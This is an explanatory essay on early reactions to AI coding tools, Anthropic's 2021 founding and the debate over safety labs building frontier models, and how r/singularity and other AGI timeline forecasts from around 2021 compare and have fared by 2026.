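The quoted Reddit users who saw danger in Copilot were worried about bad software. One expected it to suggest code "because it's common rather than good", and OpenAI had found roughly the same thing in its experiment with buggy prompts. Another called Copilot "frankly dangerous" for critical work and wrote that their workplace had banned it.

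The comments run from June 2021 to March 2025 and the quotations are undated, so some may concern much later versions of Copilot. The filtering also makes it impossible to tell how common these worries were. To keep the number of Reddit comments manageable, the researchers read only those containing at least one of six words, such as "violate", "leak" or "trust". This would have excluded complaints about licences that used none of those words and, presumably, comments about jobs. The word "security" would have caught mentions of "job security", but the reviewers were looking for comments about computer security.

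Elsewhere, copyright seems to have been a minor concern. *Exploring the Problems, their Causes and Solutions of AI Pair Programming* (2023) found that copyright and policy made up 3.3 percent of the Copilot problems people reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow. But people mostly use those sites to get a tool working, and programmers who objected to Copilot on principle may never have installed it.

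Cheng and colleagues studied how such discussions affected their readers. In July and August 2022 they interviewed 17 developers, recruited through Reddit, Twitter and LinkedIn, who had read or posted about AI coding tools online. The developers used Reddit and other online communities to find out what a tool could do before relying on it. They wanted to see how it performed on real projects, including where it failed. One had read that Tabnine, a Copilot rival, wrote 20 to 30 percent of the code in a file, but stopped using it after finding that it mostly finished lines.

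The interviewees also came across warnings. One young programmer had never considered licensing before seeing a debate on GitHub, and afterwards felt a need to be "a little more careful". Another thought that public discussion of Copilot's security problems had made the worst outcomes less likely. The 17 interviewees already followed these discussions, so they do not represent programmers in general, and the study seldom separates Reddit from other sites. Two of its four authors worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and a third was a Microsoft intern. Still, the study suggests that the arguments reached some people who were using the tools and had not thought about the risks.

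### Forecasts about programmers' jobs

One of those interviewees avoided general discussions of AI because so many started from a headline like "AI is going to take your job". Cheng and colleagues describe this as a problem with general platforms such as Twitter and Reddit, though the interviewee did not name a site. Neither their interviews nor the security study can show what Reddit's programmers expected for their own jobs in 2021.

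Chen and colleagues at OpenAI thought Codex might make software somewhat cheaper to produce, but programmers also spend time conferring with colleagues, writing designs and updating old systems. Someone would still have to write precise prompts and review the results. Codex also did well enough on interview-style questions that employers might have to change how they screened applicants.

They wrote that over a longer period, better tools could displace some programmers or make them more productive. The tools might also only appear to save time, by producing sloppier code that colleagues then had to review and test. The authors called these predictions highly preliminary, and they cover so many outcomes that they are hard to prove wrong.

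The warning about sloppy code has held up fairly well. By the end of 2024, more than 50,000 organizations had adopted Copilot, according to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. They also cite a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, which found security flaws in about 30 percent of Copilot's Python and JavaScript suggestions. At that rate, programmers must use some of the time they save on writing to check the code, or the flaws end up in the product. These figures don't show whether programmers lost work. But OpenAI had tied its mild short-term forecast to Codex's "current capability level", which other models had far surpassed within three years.

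## Anthropic's founding and the AGI forecasts on r/singularity

The four Codex co-authors who had moved to Anthropic were part of a larger departure from OpenAI. On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for research on AI safety. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, was chief executive, and his sister Daniela was president. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* reported that about 12 other former OpenAI researchers had joined them, and that the amount raised was 6.5 times the average for a Series A, an early funding round. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the investors, who included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a longtime leader of Google.

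Anthropic planned to spend the money on large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust", meaning that people should be able to direct them, understand how they work and rely on them. Tech Brew noted that the company gave few details of how it would do this. Daniela Amodei said the team would focus on research for some months and hoped to share more later in the year.

### Should a safety company build frontier models?

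Dario Amodei said in the announcement that Anthropic wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. Anthropic therefore planned from the start to make AI more powerful as well as safer. Some people who worried about losing control of AI thought a safety company should not make it more powerful.

One argument in Anthropic's favor is that some faults become serious only in large models. The Codex researchers, for example, had just found that buggy prompts worsened larger models' code more than smaller models' code, a problem that a laboratory confined to small models might have underestimated. Supporters also argue that other companies will build frontier models anyway, so cautious people should be among the leaders, where they can find dangers early and set an example.

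Critics reply that another well-funded laboratory gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Safety research can also speed up AI development, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. The founders had also contributed to the race themselves. Anthropic listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among its team's earlier work, and any competitor can use scaling laws to estimate how much a larger model will improve.

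The argument about faults in large models seems sound, but it only shows that safety researchers need access to such models, not that they need to sell them. The claim that others would have built them anyway is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what OpenAI's rivals would have done without the founders' earlier work. The dispute has continued, with a later critic from the AI safety community arguing that the founders had sped up AI development from the start and given flawed safety reasons for doing so.

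No study or news report seems to record what Reddit users thought of the 2021 announcement. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, dates the creation of r/Anthropic to 4 February 2023, more than 20 months after the announcement. People could have discussed the company on r/ControlProblem, which had existed since 2015, but Anthropic had no product for them to try or complain about.

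### How big r/singularity was

r/singularity dates from January 2008, and it was much smaller in 2021 than it is now. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a directory page, lists 33,000 members for 2020 and 42,000 for 2021. These look like totals, but they must be the numbers gained each year. If they were totals, the forum would have shrunk from 1.8 million members in 2024 to 342,000 in 2025, yet the same page gives it about 4 million today. Added together, the yearly figures come to about 4.09 million, even with 2022 missing.

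The gains from 2013 to 2021 add up to about 129,000, which is only a rough estimate of the forum's size at the end of 2021 because the directory may not count people who joined before 2013. Nearly three-fifths of the gains came in 2020 and 2021, around the time GPT-3 appeared, although the yearly gain had already doubled in 2019.

By mid-2023 the forum had more than 955,000 members, according to Qi and colleagues, and Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To* lists about 3.8 million. Members from 2021 could make up only about 3 percent of the latter figure, so later polls of r/singularity are a poor guide to what its users believed in 2021.

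### The prediction threads

In r/singularity's yearly prediction threads, users name the years in which they expect AGI, artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the singularity, and some give their reasons.

The threads had some influence outside Reddit. In 2022 a user called armandillo asked the same questions on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and credited "reddit's singularity predictions". armandillo expected something close to AGI in 2023 or 2024, AI that could do 99 percent of what humans can by 2027, and an obvious singularity by 2030. armandillo also saw a "non-negligible chance" that AI would cause an irreversible catastrophe if alignment proved as hard as some people said. One commenter objected that being good at programming doesn't make anyone good at forecasting AI, and that a prediction that ignores scaling laws "might as well be noise".

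The AGI forecasts that r/singularity users made in 2021 don't seem to be recorded in any study or news report, but forecasts of very early AGI did circulate elsewhere. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023), a personal blog post, recalls its author's 2020 Facebook prediction that AGI was only one to three years away. The author had noticed that whenever someone said GPT-3 couldn't do a task, someone else would later find a prompt that made it do the task reliably. This is a good reason not to read much into a single failure, but a weaker reason to assume that the model has undiscovered abilities.

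### The case for early dates

One of the clearest statements of the argument for early AGI came from someone who rejected its conclusion. The blogger nostalgebraist, or nost for short, drafted a long essay on language models in July 2021 and published it unfinished in November. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' case into four claims:

1. More computing power and data will keep lowering a model's loss, its error in predicting text, without any new ideas.
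2. The loss could go on falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on advanced mathematics perfectly, for example, it would need to be able to write one.
4. Models get smarter fast enough along the way for this to matter soon.

The forecast date depends on the last claim. If making a model noticeably smarter takes ten times as much computing power, a company can buy it. But if it takes 10^100 times as much, AGI would never arrive, even if the other three claims were true. Enthusiasts pointed to GPT-3, which was plainly better than GPT-2, and asked what the next step of the same kind would bring.

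Codex gave them another example, but it is weaker evidence for scaling than it looks. It beat GPT-3 at programming with less than a tenth as many parameters, so the improvement came from training on code rather than from size. Larger Codex models did do better than smaller ones, but one with 40 times as many parameters as another solved only about twice as many problems.

### Nostalgebraist's objection

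nost accepted the first three claims and doubted the fourth. He thought that most of the great advance in language models had already happened in the smallest of the new ones, and that scaling mainly made their existing strengths more reliable. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning.

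His main complaint was about how people tested GPT-3. Researchers testing whether a mouse can solve a maze put food at the end. GPT-3 had no similar incentive to perform well, because it was trained to predict how a text continues, including the mistakes a human writer would make. A prompt could therefore make the model look less capable than it was. But larger models are also better at inferring the task from the prompt, so part of their improvement may come from that rather than from being better at the task itself.

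Further training on a task is more like food in the maze, because it shows the model exactly what the researcher wants. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-3 working from a few examples did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, an older model one five-hundredth its size that had received this further training. He argued that either the tests had missed most of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had added very little. When he published the draft, he conceded that a paper from March 2021 had offered a better way to test GPT models, though he knew of no results from that method for a model as large as GPT-3.

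This is a strong objection to the enthusiasts' evidence, but it also weakens his own forecast. If prompting hides what a model can do, nobody could tell from prompts that larger models would be banal. *Updating my AI timelines* is by a writer whom many people saw as a believer in late dates. He changed his mind in late 2022, partly because he saw from ChatGPT that GPT-3 had been stronger than he thought, and that he had underestimated what a good prompt or some fine-tuning could bring out.

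### Surveys and Metaculus

The forum's 2021 answers are missing, so they can be compared with other forecasts only indirectly. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the main ones. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. An alternative question, about when machines could take over every occupation, produced a median of 2138. Grace had meant the two questions to be equivalent, so the 77-year gap suggests that many of the experts had no settled view. When the survey was repeated in 2022, the 2061 date moved only to the 2050s.

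Users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their dates much more. The site combines its users' predictions and gives more weight to people with good records. On the easier of its two main AGI questions, the forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason Alexander could find. Around April 2022, almost two years after the enthusiasts first made their argument, the forecast dropped steeply. Commenters mostly attributed that drop to PaLM, a large Google model that performed about as well as scaling laws had predicted.

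| Forecast | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (median) | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy | 2020 | AI that can do everything as well as humans | 2052 |
| Metaculus, easier question | 2020, after GPT-3 | AI passes a set of tests, including an exam and a video game | 2033 |
| armandillo | 2022 | Something close to AGI | 2023–2024 |
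| *Updating my AI timelines* | 2022 | World output grows by more than 30 percent in a year, or something as significant | 2047 |

Nobody has shown that armandillo's dates were typical of r/singularity, but if they were, the forum expected AGI to arrive decades earlier than the researchers did. The table shows that much of this disagreement could come from people predicting different things. *Updating my AI timelines* says that AI could be general and dangerous well before it sped up the economy that much.

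### Why the answers are hard to score

People choose whether to answer a prediction thread, and those who think AGI is close have more reason to join a forum about the singularity. A thread's typical answer therefore doesn't measure what Reddit users in general believed, or even what most of the forum's members believed.

A bare year also leaves out how sure the person was. Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, a person who gave it a 10 percent chance would score 0.01, and one who gave it 90 percent would score 0.81. "AGI 2025" can't be scored this way because it might mean an even chance by then, near certainty, or the most likely single year.

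LessWrong had a better way to collect forecasts than r/singularity. In 2020, *forecasting thread ai timelines* asked users to assign probabilities to ranges of years, using a tool that plotted them as a curve. This took more effort than typing a date, and only 14 people shared forecasts, according to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*.

An AGI forecast is useful only if people agree on what counts as AGI. Metaculus tied its questions to specific tests, such as passing the SAT, a US college entrance exam. This makes the forecasts possible to grade, but it can also make the predicted dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that such narrow targets probably make prediction markets look more optimistic than surveys that use broader definitions. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a later set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum,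 instead invited people to explain in the comments how they defined their terms. The median dates were 2035 for AGI and 2038.5 for the singularity, but people who chose the same date may have defined AGI quite differently.

Detailed forecasts are easier to check. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the story's predictions for the years up to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were totally correct, 9 were partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. For 2022, 7 of the 9 predictions were totally correct, but for 2024 only 7 of the 16 were. One person did the grading, and another might have judged the ambiguous cases differently.

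### What 2026 shows

AGI did not arrive by 2023 under any of the definitions above, so the earliest forecasts were wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the Metaculus median was about 2033 in early 2026, compared with about 2070 in 2020. Its 2020 figure is much later than those Alexander gives, perhaps because it follows a different question. By either account, the forecast has moved towards the enthusiasts' dates since 2020, though this does not show that the enthusiasts are right. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it graded about 2025 had overestimated progress, but noted that people who publish such predictions tend to expect a lot of progress.

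The later forecasts have also fared badly. Grace's experts guessed in 2016 that AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group guessed 2037. The 2022 group expected five nearer milestones to take between four and ten years, but according to Alexander, ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey. Nostalgebraist was wrong to expect little from language models' abstract reasoning. His doubt about scaling alone is harder to judge, because developers have since added a lot of trial-and-error training to the text prediction he was writing about.

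Someone who answered "AGI 2026" in 2021 was wrong by the definition in Grace's survey, because machines still don't do every job better and more cheaply than people. They could argue they were right by a looser standard, such as armandillo's idea of AI that greatly speeds up most work done on a computer.
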